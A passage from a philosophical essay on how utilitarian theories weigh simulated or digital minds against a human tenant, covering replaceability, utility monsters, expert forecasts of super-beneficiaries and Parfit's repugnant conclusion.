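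Singer offers a different explanation, which he calls the debit view of preferences. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. Creating a miserable child leaves debits that nobody can cancel, while creating a child who gets everything she wants leaves the ledger as it was. Creating an agent on the grid that wanted food and always found it would also leave the ledger unchanged.

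But an agent that went hungry even once would leave a debit. So would every human being, since nobody gets everything she wants, which implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer avoids this conclusion by adding a second kind of value, which doesn't depend on preferences and which a world of rich and happy lives would contain. McMahan thinks the debit view is wrong even about preferences, because it implies that nobody gains anything by getting what she wants and that the best possible life only breaks even. He accepts the view for wants like thirst, but not for the aims that give people a reason to go on living. The debit view is of little use to a hedonist, who holds that pleasure is good in itself and not just the removal of a lack.

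The asymmetry also gives odd results when a programmer chooses between happy programs. If happy lives add nothing, a program full of blissful agents is no better than one full of barely contented agents. *Population Ethics* describes a world where nearly everyone has an excellent life but a few people have a terrible disease. If only the bad lives count, an empty world would be better than this one. By the same reasoning, nobody should run a program with a million happy agents and one miserable one.

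Total utilitarians reject the asymmetry because they value a unit of happiness equally whether it goes to an existing individual or a new one. They must even say that creating an agent with a welfare of 100 is slightly better than raising an existing agent's welfare from 1 to 100, since the first adds 100 units and the second only 99.

Utilitarians can partly explain why a duty to have happy children sounds wrong. Raising a child takes years of work, so the duty would be a heavy burden, and people don't want others to enforce it. But adding agents takes a programmer almost no effort. If the programmer still seems to have no duty to add them, the burden on parents can't be the whole explanation. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer rejects any view on which we must create people just because they would be happy. He objects especially to the enormous sacrifices that total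 utilitarians would impose on everyone alive to add more happy people to the far future, even if there would be a vast number of them anyway.

On a more moderate view, we have some reason to create happy lives but a stronger reason to help those who already exist or to prevent misery. This fits most people's judgements better than either extreme, but it isn't total utilitarianism, because a unit of welfare no longer counts the same whoever has it. And unless there is a limit on how much new lives can count, a large enough program will still outweigh the tenant.

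### Pausing and deleting

A programmer can pause the agents in a way that nobody can pause the tenant, by stopping the program, saving its exact state on a disk and restarting it a year later. The agents resume in the same cells with the same estimates of where food is. They don't experience the gap, so it is hard to see how the pause could harm them.

Pausing the program might still reduce the amount of happiness. If the computer will run for ten million steps before it wears out, a pause only delays the remaining steps. If the building that houses it will be demolished on a fixed date, a week's pause means a week less of happiness. Running the program at half speed for two weeks would cause the same loss.

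Suppose the programmer saves the agents, never gets round to restarting them, and throws out the disk, which slowly decays in a landfill. A total utilitarian doesn't need to decide when the agents were harmed. She compares what happened with what would have happened if he had kept the program running, and the difference is all the happiness the agents would have had. If he would never have restarted them anyway, the decay of the disk makes no further difference.

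One argument that deletion does not harm the agents either is that the rest of their run exists as mathematics, like the digits of pi that no computer has yet printed, so switching off the machine would only stop us from seeing it. The same argument implies that running a program full of agony would not add any suffering to the world, and few people would be willing to run one on that assumption.

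### Does a new program make up for a deleted one?

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since there would be hardly any pigs without it. Singer calls this the replaceability argument. If a farmer painlessly kills one happy animal and breeds another that is just as happy, the total happiness is the same. On the total view, he says, sentient beings are like receptacles for something valuable, and breaking one doesn't matter if its contents go into another. He adds that we shouldn't take the image too seriously, because pleasure can't exist apart from whoever feels it.

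*Person-affecting utilitarianism* objects that an impersonal utilitarian sacrifices what is good for persons to a good that belongs to nobody, and so treats persons as mere containers for happiness. We normally want happiness for the sake of those who have it, not the other way around. When the programmer deletes one set of agents and starts another, the deleted agents get nothing in return.

*The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* distinguishes two ways in which a good life might make up for an early death. One way is that the animal itself is better off with a short, happy life than with none. The programmer could say this of agents he created only because he planned to reuse the computer after a year. It may justify creating them, but once they exist, deleting them still deprives them of their second year. The other way is that the world as a whole contains at least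 as much good as before, but critics of the container view do not accept this as compensation.

A preference utilitarian can say that whether a program may be replaced depends on what it wants. Singer thinks that beings who are conscious but not self-aware are replaceable, because they have no desires about their future that death could frustrate. If such animals died in their sleep and others woke in their place, the change would make no difference from the animals' point of view. A person who wants to finish her studies or see her children grow up loses something by dying that a new person's birth can't make up for.

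The agents on the grid seem to be like the animals, since they don't know that they exist. But one commentator on Singer's chapter points out that a cow crossing a field wants to reach the greener grass, and dying on the way would frustrate that desire. If a learning agent wants the food three cells away, deleting it frustrates its desire too. This is a small loss, though, and the programmer could avoid it by waiting until the agent had eaten.

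The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that preferences could protect people from replacement either. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, he asked, why can't new preferences created to replace it? Singer answers with the debit view, on which creating and satisfying a new preference gains nothing. But in a reply to his commentators, published by the National Humanities Center (2011), he agrees that credits can outweigh debits. He claims only that an equally good new life doesn't make up for killing someone, and leaves open whether a much better one might.

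McMahan argues against Singer that if the value in new lives can justify the disappointments they bring, then enough of it must also be able to outweigh one person's desire to live. If no amount can outweigh an existing desire, it can't outweigh the frustrated desires of new people either, which again implies that nobody should be born. McMahan concludes that a utilitarian can avoid replacing people only by accepting the prior-existence view, which McMahan rejects because of what it implies about miserable lives. He instead gives up utilitarianism and accepts a rule against killing that doesn't depend on totals.

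Total utilitarians can argue against replacement by appealing to its side effects. People who knew that somebody might replace them would live in fear, and their friends would grieve. But the agents on the grid feel no such fear, and a programmer could keep the plan secret from more intelligent agents. A total utilitarian therefore has to accept that replacing the agents would be an improvement if everything else were equal. This conclusion isn't very shocking for agents that can't think about the future, but it is much worse for simulated people with plans and friends. It would be just as bad for biological people.

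Each of Parfit's two women will have one child whatever she decides, whereas replacing someone adds an extra life. Their case therefore doesn't clearly support replacement, even if we conclude from it that which person we create can matter just as much as what we do for someone who already exists. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Either choice provides sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons for both.

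### The bake sale

Suppose a student group that wants to do as much good as possible has raised money with a bake sale. It usually buys nets that protect people from malaria. One member suggests buying a powerful computer instead and using it to run simulated human minds programmed to be happy. She says they can run ten thousand such minds for the price of one net.

If one net in a thousand saves a child who then lives another fifty happy years, each net adds an average of about 18 days, or 438 hours, of happy life. Ten thousand minds, each as happy as the child, would together have that much happy life in less than three minutes. If there is only a 1% chance that the minds feel anything, they would need about 4.4 hours to provide the same expected amount.

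A total utilitarian can also count the illness that the nets prevent, the grief they spare parents and the good that the children may do when they grow up. She can add that the group may never raise money again once people hear how it spent the last donations. These considerations are serious, but the student can outweigh them by running the computer for longer. The minds are as complex as ours, so we can't dismiss them as too simple to matter much.

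On the prior-existence view, the group should buy the nets, because the children exist and the minds do not. The average view has the same result if the simulated lives are very short, because each would contain little welfare. But if the minds have been running for a year and the money is for next month's electricity, they are existing beings who will lose their lives without help. Even on the prior-existence view, keeping them alive may then do more good than buying the nets. Many people who would reject the original proposal may find this one harder to dismiss. They may have objected to paying for new happiness while children are dying, rather than to helping minds in a computer.

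The problem of sharing resources also affects people who aren't utilitarians. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that some digital minds could make the world more valuable from an impartial point of view, but also make common norms much more demanding for everyone else. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* gives the example of a state that pays every citizen, human or digital, the same basic income. With enough digital citizens, it could not afford to pay humans enough to live on. Total utilitarians might have to go further and give up everything to minds that make better use of it, even if humanity died out. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* recommends exploring a bargain in which digital minds would get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, which might still leave humans very well off in a large enough economy.

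### Better without being required

Scalar utilitarianism only ranks acts as better or worse, so a total utilitarian who accepts it can deny that anyone *must* put the computer first, even if she can't avoid concluding that it should come first. *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (Norcross 2006) defends this view with an example about charity.

Suppose people have a duty to give away 10% of their income. Smith is hesitating between 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%. For each of them, the extra 1% is $5,000. A utilitarian should put the same effort into persuading either man to give the larger amount, because the people who need the money gain just as much from Jones's $5,000 as from Smith's. Persuading Smith would matter more only if the line at 10% were important in itself. Norcross thinks that any line would be equally arbitrary, including one that counts only the best possible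 act as right.

The same reasoning applies to the tenant's electricity. If each night's supply is worth 200 units to the agents and 100 to him, giving them one night a week produces a net gain of 100 units, six nights 600 and seven nights 700. Each night adds the same 100 units, including the seventh. A scalar utilitarian can praise the tenant for giving up one night without saying that he does wrong by keeping the other six.

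Some philosophers think utilitarians need not give up right and wrong. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, replies that the charity argument shows only that consequentialists don't care what is permissible. He accepts that a scalar theory can guide action to some extent, but denies that we could drop "ought" without serious loss. *Is Norcross right about right* also finds Norcross's arguments against the traditional accounts unpersuasive. Norcross thinks a ranking gives enough guidance. Knowing how much better cauliflower is for him than pizza gives him a reason to choose it, even if nobody commands him to.

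If Norcross is right, "must" doesn't belong in line 4, and someone who thinks it monstrous to call the tenant a wrongdoer for keeping warm can agree with the utilitarian. The utilitarian doesn't have to blame him either. As Norcross points out, blaming someone is itself an act, and for a utilitarian its value depends on its results. Blaming the tenant for keeping warm is unlikely to do much good.

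But the theory still ranks running the computer above heating the tenant's flat, and the scalar view may even make this look worse, because it also measures how much better one option is than the other. Heating the flat is worse than running the computer by 100 units with a thousand agents and by 19,900 with a hundred thousand, so the reason to turn off the heating is much stronger in the second case.

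The utilitarian advice to follow familiar moral rules instead of calculating rests on a distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A criterion specifies what makes one act better than another, while a decision procedure is a way of choosing what to do, such as following a rule or trusting a habit. A utilitarian should use whichever procedure has the best results. Norcross allows that people may be happier if they keep believing in a clear line between right and wrong, even though he thinks there isn't one.

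A good rule for our world might be never to take heating, food or medicine from people to benefit a program. Nobody can yet tell which programs are happy, and if happy programs had a claim on the electricity supply, every programmer would have a motive to say that his program was happy. Most people would also refuse to cooperate. A utilitarian can therefore support the rule sincerely, and keep to it even when she calculates that running the computer would produce more happiness.

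How long she should keep to it depends on what people find out. Our rules about killing, sharing and having children developed among beings that nobody could copy, pause or restart. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that simply applying current human norms to digital minds would not always be appropriate. If researchers learned to recognise happy programs and to stop people making false claims about them, the best rule might give those programs a share of the electricity.

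In the stipulated version, we already know that the agents are happy and how much they would gain, so the usual reasons for trusting the rule instead of the calculation are much weaker. A utilitarian can still say that a person who takes heating from others is dangerous to have around, and that we should raise people to be unwilling to do it. But neither point changes which outcome her theory ranks higher.

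## One enormously happy program

The agents on the grid outweigh the tenant because there are so many of them. A single program could also outweigh him if it got enough happiness out of each unit of electricity. Such a program would be a utility monster, a being that Robert Nozick invented to argue against utilitarianism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

### Nozick's argument

In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes utility monsters, who get "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others than ..." Each sacrifice to the monster raises total utility, so under utilitarianism we should keep making sacrifices until we have nothing left to give. Nozick finds this unacceptable and counts it against the theory.

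A utility monster gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. A starving man gains more from a loaf of bread than the baker loses by giving it to him, but he isn't a utility monster, because after a few loaves he is full and the next one is worth more to somebody else. No human keeps gaining in the way a monster does, but a program might. Suppose, as in the stipulated version, that the computer runs one agent, that this agent really feels happy, and that every extra unit of electricity makes it happier by the same amount.

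Now divide 100 units of electricity between the tenant and the program. The tenant's welfare from x units is 10√x. His first unit brings him 10 units of welfare, but it takes three more to bring another 10, and once he has 81 he needs all of the remaining 19 to gain 10 again. The program gains k for every unit it receives. The total is therefore

total = 10√x + k(100 − x)

When the tenant has x units of electricity, a little more benefits him at a rate of 5/√x per unit. If this differs from the program's rate, k, the total rises when electricity is moved to whichever of them benefits more from it. The total is therefore highest when the two rates are equal, at x = 25/k².

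| Program's gain per unit (k) | Units the tenant keeps | His welfare | Program's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 25 | 187.5 | 212.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |

With all the electricity to himself, the tenant would have a welfare of 100. Having more tenants wouldn't help him, even if each added as much electricity. If a million tenants had the same needs and 100 units of electricity each, the division with the highest total welfare for k = 10 would still leave each of them a quarter of a unit.

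Under the formula, the tenant always gets some electricity, because the first small amount is worth so much to him. But real people need a minimum to stay alive. Suppose the tenant dies, with a welfare of zero, unless he gets 5 units, and that his welfare above this minimum is 10√(x − 5). When k is 2, he should get 11.25 units. When k is 3, the best allocation that keeps him alive gives him about 7.8 units and a welfare of 16.7, but the same electricity would give the program 23.3. Total welfare is then highest if the program gets all the electricity and he freezes to death. This happens once k exceeds √5, or about 2.24, so even a fairly mild utility monster is enough.

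### Can anyone imagine it?

Giving all of mankind's resources to one being would produce the most happiness only if that being's life were millions of times more worth living than ours. Parfit (1986) says in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* that we cannot imagine such a life even dimly, and that we cannot test a moral principle on a case we cannot imagine.

*A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) takes Parfit to mean that no such being exists, and answers that we may still have to consider merely possible monsters. But Parfit agrees that we can't defend utilitarianism against a case just by showing that the case is technically impossible. He thinks we can fairly test utilitarianism on an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living, although nobody could create such a population, because we can imagine what each life would be like.

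His doubt is strongest when the monster takes from everyone in the world. If eight billion people each gave up 99.75 of their 100 units to a program with k = 10, the program would be about 80 billion times as happy as any of them could have been. With only one tenant, the program would be not quite ten times as happy as he could have been. That is still hard to picture, but one might imagine a life as good as the tenant's that lasts ten times as long. A critic can use this smaller case, though a single cold tenant is less shocking than the sacrifice of all humanity.

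### Nine ways to gain more from less

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary" rather than a "utility monster", because they consider "monster" an insult. They describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, individually or as a group. Several of these require only feelings that humans already have.

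Digital minds could be numerous, because anyone with spare hardware can copy software, and each could need little energy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A digital mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours could also live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

A single program can use ever more electricity only by running faster. According to an estimate that Shulman and Bostrom cite, running a mind twice as fast would at first take about twice as much hardware, so each additional unit of hardware would add roughly the same amount of experience. This is the straight line that k describes. It would bend as the hardware approached its physical limits and further gains in speed took more resources. Speeding up an existing program also avoids one objection to creating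 happy agents. On the prior-existence view, new agents' happiness is no reason to create them, but the extra years would go to a being that already exists.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest changing how often a mind feels good. We enjoy food less as our hunger fades, and boredom and tolerance wear down most other pleasures. Programmers could leave out these limits, letting a mind spend nearly all its time in states that people reach only occasionally. This would not require pleasure more intense than ours.

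Another path does require more intense feeling. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose every chance of reproducing, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer could make pleasures as strong as the worst pains, and perhaps stronger than anything a human brain can feel. Shulman and Bostrom call this path more speculative, and Parfit's doubt applies fully to it.

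The argument works differently for preferences. One could build a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. It would be satisfied at once and would then have no use for the tenant's electricity, so a programmer would have to keep making new minds like it to outweigh him. The alternative is a mind with enormously strong preferences. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this is harder to make sense of, since multiplying the strength of all an agent's preferences by a thousand doesn't change what it chooses.

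On an objective-list view, a digital mind could gain well-being by knowing more than any human, having more and deeper friendships, and never doing anything wrong. These goods may require very little additional pleasure.

The most efficient size for a mind depends on how welfare grows with the resources used to build and run it. If welfare grows more slowly than resources, many tiny minds produce the most total welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones do. For example, if welfare is the square root of resources, one mind using 100 units produces 10 units of welfare, while a hundred minds using one unit each produce 100. If welfare is the square of resources, the single mind produces 10,000 and the hundred small ones still produce 100. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

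### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about whether such beings were likely to matter soon. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system that can have subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more.

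One question concerned digital minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. Assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, participants estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare would come from these high-capacity minds ten years after its creation. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%.

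If each such mind had exactly 1,000 times a human's welfare, one for about every 12,000 human-level minds would be enough to reach a 7.5% share. Some participants thought the real share would be close to either 0% or 100%, because a few such minds could account for most of the total.

Some participants doubted that anyone could build such a program within ten years, or that a company would want to, since many simple systems would be cheaper and easier to manage. These are good reasons for a low forecast, but they don't help a utilitarian, because the critic only needs the case to be possible. Other doubts are more useful to her. Welfare might not rise in proportion to computing power, because extra processing could help a mind tell similar states apart without making it much happier. Some participants also questioned whether "1,000 times" a human's welfare means anything.

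Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds plausible or important. Most participants reported some connection to communities that take the subject seriously, such as effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible. Even so, most were sceptical about super-beneficiaries, though the question covered only the first ten years.

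### Getting full and reaching a limit

Utilitarians have a good answer to Nozick when it comes to human beings, because the more money people have, the less they gain from a little more. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) points out that small improvements for a hundred other people, or significant ones for ten, outweigh a trillionaire's loss. This is a strong argument for taxing trillionaires, and it suggests that no society we know contains a utility monster. But the answer depends on how human welfare responds to money, and a programmer may be able to build a mind whose welfare responds differently.

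A program can also end up with nearly all the electricity even if its gains diminish just as a person's do. Suppose it gets 10m√y units of welfare from y units of electricity, m times what the tenant would get from the same amount. Total welfare is highest when the program has m² times as much electricity as the tenant. If m is 2, he keeps 20 of the 100 units, but if m is 10, he keeps slightly less than one. *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* makes the general point that unless returns diminish to zero, one can always posit a more talented monster.

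The program is much less alarming if its returns do reach zero. Barta imagines giants who get twice as much nourishment from a pound of food as miniature humans do, although both eventually get full. Until there is enough for everyone, the giants may get priority. Barta sees nothing wrong with this, because we already give tall people more food and badly injured people more treatment.

A related reply is that there is an upper limit on how well a life can go, however much electricity the program gets. In *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021), Chappell finds such a limit plausible. He thinks it would be irrational to give up fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred more or instant death, which suggests that the second fifty years are worth less than the first. One explanation is that people can complete their most important projects in a normal lifetime, so further years add little.

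Suppose no life can contain more than 1,000 units of welfare. A program with k = 10 then stops benefiting after 100 units of electricity. If a million tenants supply that electricity equally, each gives up only a ten-thousandth of a unit, so the limit protects humanity very well. But it doesn't protect a lone tenant, since the program can still use all but a quarter of his 100 units. The programmer could also start a second program when the first reached the limit, moving from one very happy life to a large population.

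Hedonists also have trouble justifying the limit. Chappell's explanation appeals to projects, but a program that only feels bliss has no projects to complete. Its second century may feel exactly as good as its first, so a hedonist needs some other reason to count the second century for less.

### A monster in agony

Following Parfit, Chappell thinks that the badness of suffering cannot plausibly have an upper limit, even if happiness does. He uses this to reverse Nozick's case with a "Negative Utility Monster" that lives for an extremely long time, cannot die, and suffers immensely at every moment. We have a large pile of unowned resources, and anything in it that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of agony.

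Utilitarianism implies that we should give the suffering monster everything, and Chappell finds this very plausible. Many people who would never give everything to a happy monster will agree with him. If they are right, letting one being's interests outweigh everyone else's is not absurd in itself, and a critic has to explain what else is wrong with the original case of the happy monster.

Chappell then imagines that the monster needs resources that people already own and will die without. To set aside concern for future generations, he assumes that humanity is in its last few years. He grants that the utilitarian verdict is now much less obviously right, but still considers it defensible, because it seems unfair that the monster should suffer just because people had the resources first. A critic may feel that this concedes a lot, since Nozick was talking about sacrifice, and the example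 is least convincing when people have to sacrifice something.

A program makes an awkward negative monster because one can usually end its suffering by switching it off, which leaves the tenant his heating. The example needs a program that nobody can stop but that suffers less when it has more power. Suppose such a program starts with a welfare of −1,000 and gains 10 for every unit of electricity. Under utilitarianism, the tenant should again keep a quarter of a unit, and the program ends at −2.5. The calculation is the same as for the happy program because it depends only on how much each of them gains from a unit, not on how well off they were to begin with.

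Chappell offers two explanations of why the cases nevertheless seem so different. The first is that we can't really imagine the happy monster, so we picture a creature with a modest limit on its happiness and correctly judge that feeding everyone to it would be a terrible mistake. The second is that we care more about helping those who are badly off.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One simple version adds up the square roots of everyone's welfare instead of the welfare itself. With k = 10 for the happy program, this version lets the tenant keep about 8 units of electricity instead of a quarter of a unit. But if k rises to 100, he keeps only about 1.8 units, so a sufficiently efficient program still gets nearly all the electricity.

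Prioritarians also face their own version of the utility monster, which Chappell credits to Theron Pummer. If one being is vastly worse off than everyone else, prioritarianism may justify greatly harming all the others to give that being the slightest relief. A total utilitarian can't adopt prioritarianism without giving up impartiality, but she can use it as a rule of thumb, since the same resources usually do more good for people who have little.

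Some people would rather spread benefits widely than give priority to anyone. In a case that a referee suggested to Chappell, the monster's welfare is −220 and nine others are at −200. Each of ten available resources would relieve two points of suffering for the monster or one for anyone else. Giving them all to the monster brings everyone to −200, while giving one to each leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199. Chappell prefers the first option because he thinks it is unfair to treat everyone identically when one of them needs more. He allows that he may be wrong, but thinks his critics' intuition is too tentative to be a strong objection to utilitarianism.

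### Rights against the monster

Nozick's own solution is to limit what we may do to a person, whatever the effect on total happiness. He calls these limits side constraints. Nobody may take the tenant's electricity against his will, even if the program would gain a thousand times what he lost. This protects the tenant by giving up utilitarianism, as Nozick intends. He isn't sure how strict the limits should be. He asks whether we couldn't cause a person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering, and suggests that the limits may relax in such cases.

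Barta objects that this solution fails in Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, where it would be monstrous to refuse help for fear of getting wet. But a limit on what others may do to me doesn't imply that I may refuse to help. The tenant might have a duty to give up an evening's heating for a program in agony, even if the programmer has no right to shut off his heat.

A more serious problem is that rights protect only what is already ours. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if nobody violated anyone's rights, super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and natural resources. If the tenant pays for his own heating, Nozick's constraints protect it. If he depends on a public heating grant, the government has to decide who should get the money, and most people think that decision should depend partly on need and benefit.

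Nozick's constraints rest on the idea that people are separate, so a gain to one can't make up for a loss to another. Chappell's *The Separateness of Persons Objection* illustrates the worry with Connie, who has to choose which person to save and is as indifferent as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell has argued elsewhere that a utilitarian needn't be like Connie, because she can value each individual for his own sake and not just as a contribution to the sum. She can therefore regret what happens to the tenant in a way that nobody regrets handing over two tens. But if she still thinks the program's gain outweighs his loss, the tenant ends up just as cold.

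### Refusing to compare

The economist's answer to Nozick is that it makes no sense to say that one person gets more utility than another. Barta quotes Daniel Hausman, who argued in 1995 that differences in utility are arbitrary and that a utility monster is therefore impossible. This reply has some force because the tenant and the agents on the grid have no common unit of utility.

Barta answers that one could design an agent with a transparent mind, so that anyone could see its welfare. This doesn't help much, because a programmer can read every number in a learning agent without finding out how happy it is. Barta's better answer is that we often have to act as though we could compare the welfare of different individuals. A doctor with only one dose of painkiller still chooses between a patient with a crushed leg and one with a sore thumb, even though the pains belong to different people.

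Utilitarians can't add up welfare without comparing it between individuals. They could say that such comparisons are possible among humans but not between a human and a program, which is a reasonable view of actual software. In the stipulated version of the thought experiment, however, the critic specifies how much welfare the program gains, so utilitarians must either accept the figure or explain why no such figure could be true.

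### Humans and other animals

Nozick mentions utility monsters while criticising a view he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we may sacrifice animals whenever the total benefit is greater, but may not sacrifice people for the benefit of others. If people always gained more from killing an animal than the animal lost, people would be utility monsters compared with animals, and the view would imply that we should sacrifice nearly every animal. Nozick thinks the view puts animals too far below people.

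The comparison is uncomfortable for anyone who finds the happy program absurd. A town might poison the mice in a field to build a hospital, on the grounds that people will gain more than the mice lose. If that is a good argument, it is hard to see why the field shouldn't then go to the program if it would gain more than people would lose.

It isn't always clear that humans gain more. Nozick imagines a man who enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but the only place he can swing it is in front of a cow, and he would smash her skull. He could touch his toes instead, but that would be less fun. Few people think the extra fun justifies killing the cow, and Nozick doesn't think the extra pleasure Americans get from eating meat justifies killing animals either.

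People may also favour humans simply because they are human. In the forum discussion *Humans are utility monsters*, one commenter says he would let more than one stranger die to save his mother. Another participant notes that this doesn't make his family utility monsters. He loves them more than he loves strangers, but their welfare needn't be any greater. Loyalty of this kind could justify keeping the electricity from the program, but an impartial utilitarian can't appeal to it.

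One could instead say that humans have a higher moral status than mice because we can reason, plan and understand one another. The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds a view like this, in which status comes in degrees and depends on a being's mental capacities. Shulman and Bostrom note that on such a view a digital mind could have a higher status than ours, and they call such a mind a "super-patient". The same amount of suffering would then matter more in the program than in the tenant, so the program could have a stronger claim to the electricity even if it gained no more from it than he did.

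## Very many slightly happy programs

A critic who can't describe one program with an enormous amount of happiness can instead imagine a great many programs that are each only slightly happy. Suppose that ten billion people each have a welfare of 80, which is an excellent life. Their total welfare is 8 × 10^11. Now suppose that another world has no people, only programs, and that each program really feels happy but has a welfare of just 0.001. A thousand programs add up to one unit of welfare, so 8 × 10^14 of them have the same total as the people. If there is one more program, total utilitarianism ranks the programs' world above the people's.

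Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes his original wording. For any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living."

Parfit compared populations of people. Nobody could feed 800 trillion people, but programs are easy to copy, so his conclusion is less far-fetched when the lives are simulated. The simulated version is also harsher than the case of the tenant, who only had to spend a night in the cold, because the choice is now between a world with people and a world without them.

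### Reaching the conclusion in small steps

One might think that the conclusion only shows what is wrong with adding up welfare. But Parfit also reached it by steps that don't rely on totals. With programs, they go like this:

1. In world A, ten billion people have a welfare of 80.
2. World A+ has the same people, still at 80, and ten billion programs at 40. The programs use electricity that nobody else could have used, so they cost the people nothing. A+ seems no worse than A.
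3. In world B, the same people and programs all have a welfare of 62. The average in A+ was 60, so B has a higher average as well as less inequality. B seems better than A+.

If A+ is no worse than A, and B is better than A+, then B is better than A, provided we can compare these worlds. We can start again from B, add twenty billion programs with a welfare of 31, and then set everyone's welfare to just over 48. Each round doubles the population and multiplies each individual's welfare by 0.775. After 45 rounds, about 3.5 × 10^23 people and programs each have a welfare below 0.001, and by the same reasoning their world is better than A.

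Adding the programs is the easiest step to doubt, since it makes the world less equal and, on average, less happy. But suppose the programs also do useful work that raises the people from 80 to 81. Everyone who would have existed anyway is then better off, and the programs have lives worth living. Someone who still objects must think that adding such lives can be bad enough to outweigh a gain to every existing person.

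A more radical response is to deny that "better than" is transitive. B could then be better than A+, and A+ better than A, although A is better than B. But consequentialists usually hold that an act is right only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. If all three worlds were available, every choice would be wrong, because each world is worse than one of the others.

### Other ways of adding up

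On the average view, A is better than A+, because the programs lower the average from 80 to 60. This blocks the argument at the start. But the average view has strange results for worlds full of pain, and it also implies that a world containing one program at 81 is better than a world of ten billion people at 80. It can even favour adding an agent in agony over adding contented programs, because one agent at −100 lowers the average in A by less than ten programs at 40 would. Philosophers call this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

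Critical-level views keep the sum but subtract a fixed amount, c, for each life:

value = sum of (welfare − c) over all lives

If c is 1, the ten billion people are worth 7.9 × 10^11, while each program at 0.001 makes the world worse by 0.999, so no number of these programs can outweigh the people. But the view also has a Sadistic Conclusion, that adding one agent at −100 is better than adding 102 slightly happy programs, because the agent subtracts 101 and the programs subtract nearly 102. Choosing c is also hard. With c at 1, about 7.9 × 10^14 programs at 1.001 still match the people, and a welfare of 1.001 may not be much to live for. If c is raised to 30, adding those programs makes the world worse, but so does having a child with a welfare of 29, even though she is glad to be alive.

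Variable-value views treat an extra happy life as more valuable when there are few others. On such a view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, Noah had a much stronger obligation to have children after the Flood than we do today. One version multiplies average welfare by a number that grows with the population, n, but never exceeds a limit. For example:

value = average welfare × 20 billion × n / (n + 10 billion)

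For the ten billion people, this gives 80 × 10 billion, or 8 × 10^11. For programs at 0.001, the value never exceeds 20 million, however many there are. But adding one more life to the ten billion people changes the value by roughly that life's welfare minus 40. Adding an agent at −100 therefore lowers the value by about 140, and adding four slightly happy programs lowers it by about 160, so it is again better to add the agent in agony than the four programs.

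One could avoid this by limiting only the value of happy lives and counting all misery in full, but then, strangely, many copies of a good situation can be bad overall. Suppose a data centre runs a million blissful programs and one miserable one, which seems good overall. If the happy programs can never be worth more than 10^12 in total, and each miserable one subtracts 100, then ten billion copies of the data centre are worth nothing at best, and more copies make the world bad, even though every copy contains the same mixture of lives as the original.

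### Happiness too small to count

Perhaps some goods are so much better than others that no quantity of the lesser good can make up for losing the greater. Parfit imagined a series of worlds that lose Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, until people have only muzak and potatoes. If no amount of muzak can make up for losing Mozart, then by the same reasoning no number of slightly happy programs can outweigh the people. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit tries to defend a strong form of this idea.

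The difficulty is that a long series of days could lead from the best day possible to a day of muzak and potatoes, with each day worse than the one before by no more than a pinprick. If some number of the best days is better than any number of the worst, then somewhere in the series, some number of days of one kind must be better than any number of days of the next kind, even though the two kinds differ by no more than a pinprick.

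A related argument concerns the size of benefits rather than their quality. *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (Lohmar 2025) considers the claim that no number of small benefits can outweigh a vastly larger benefit to another individual. This claim explains why many people would save one life rather than cure any number of headaches. It would also mean that no number of creatures or programs could outweigh a human's largest benefits if each could gain only a tiny fraction as much.

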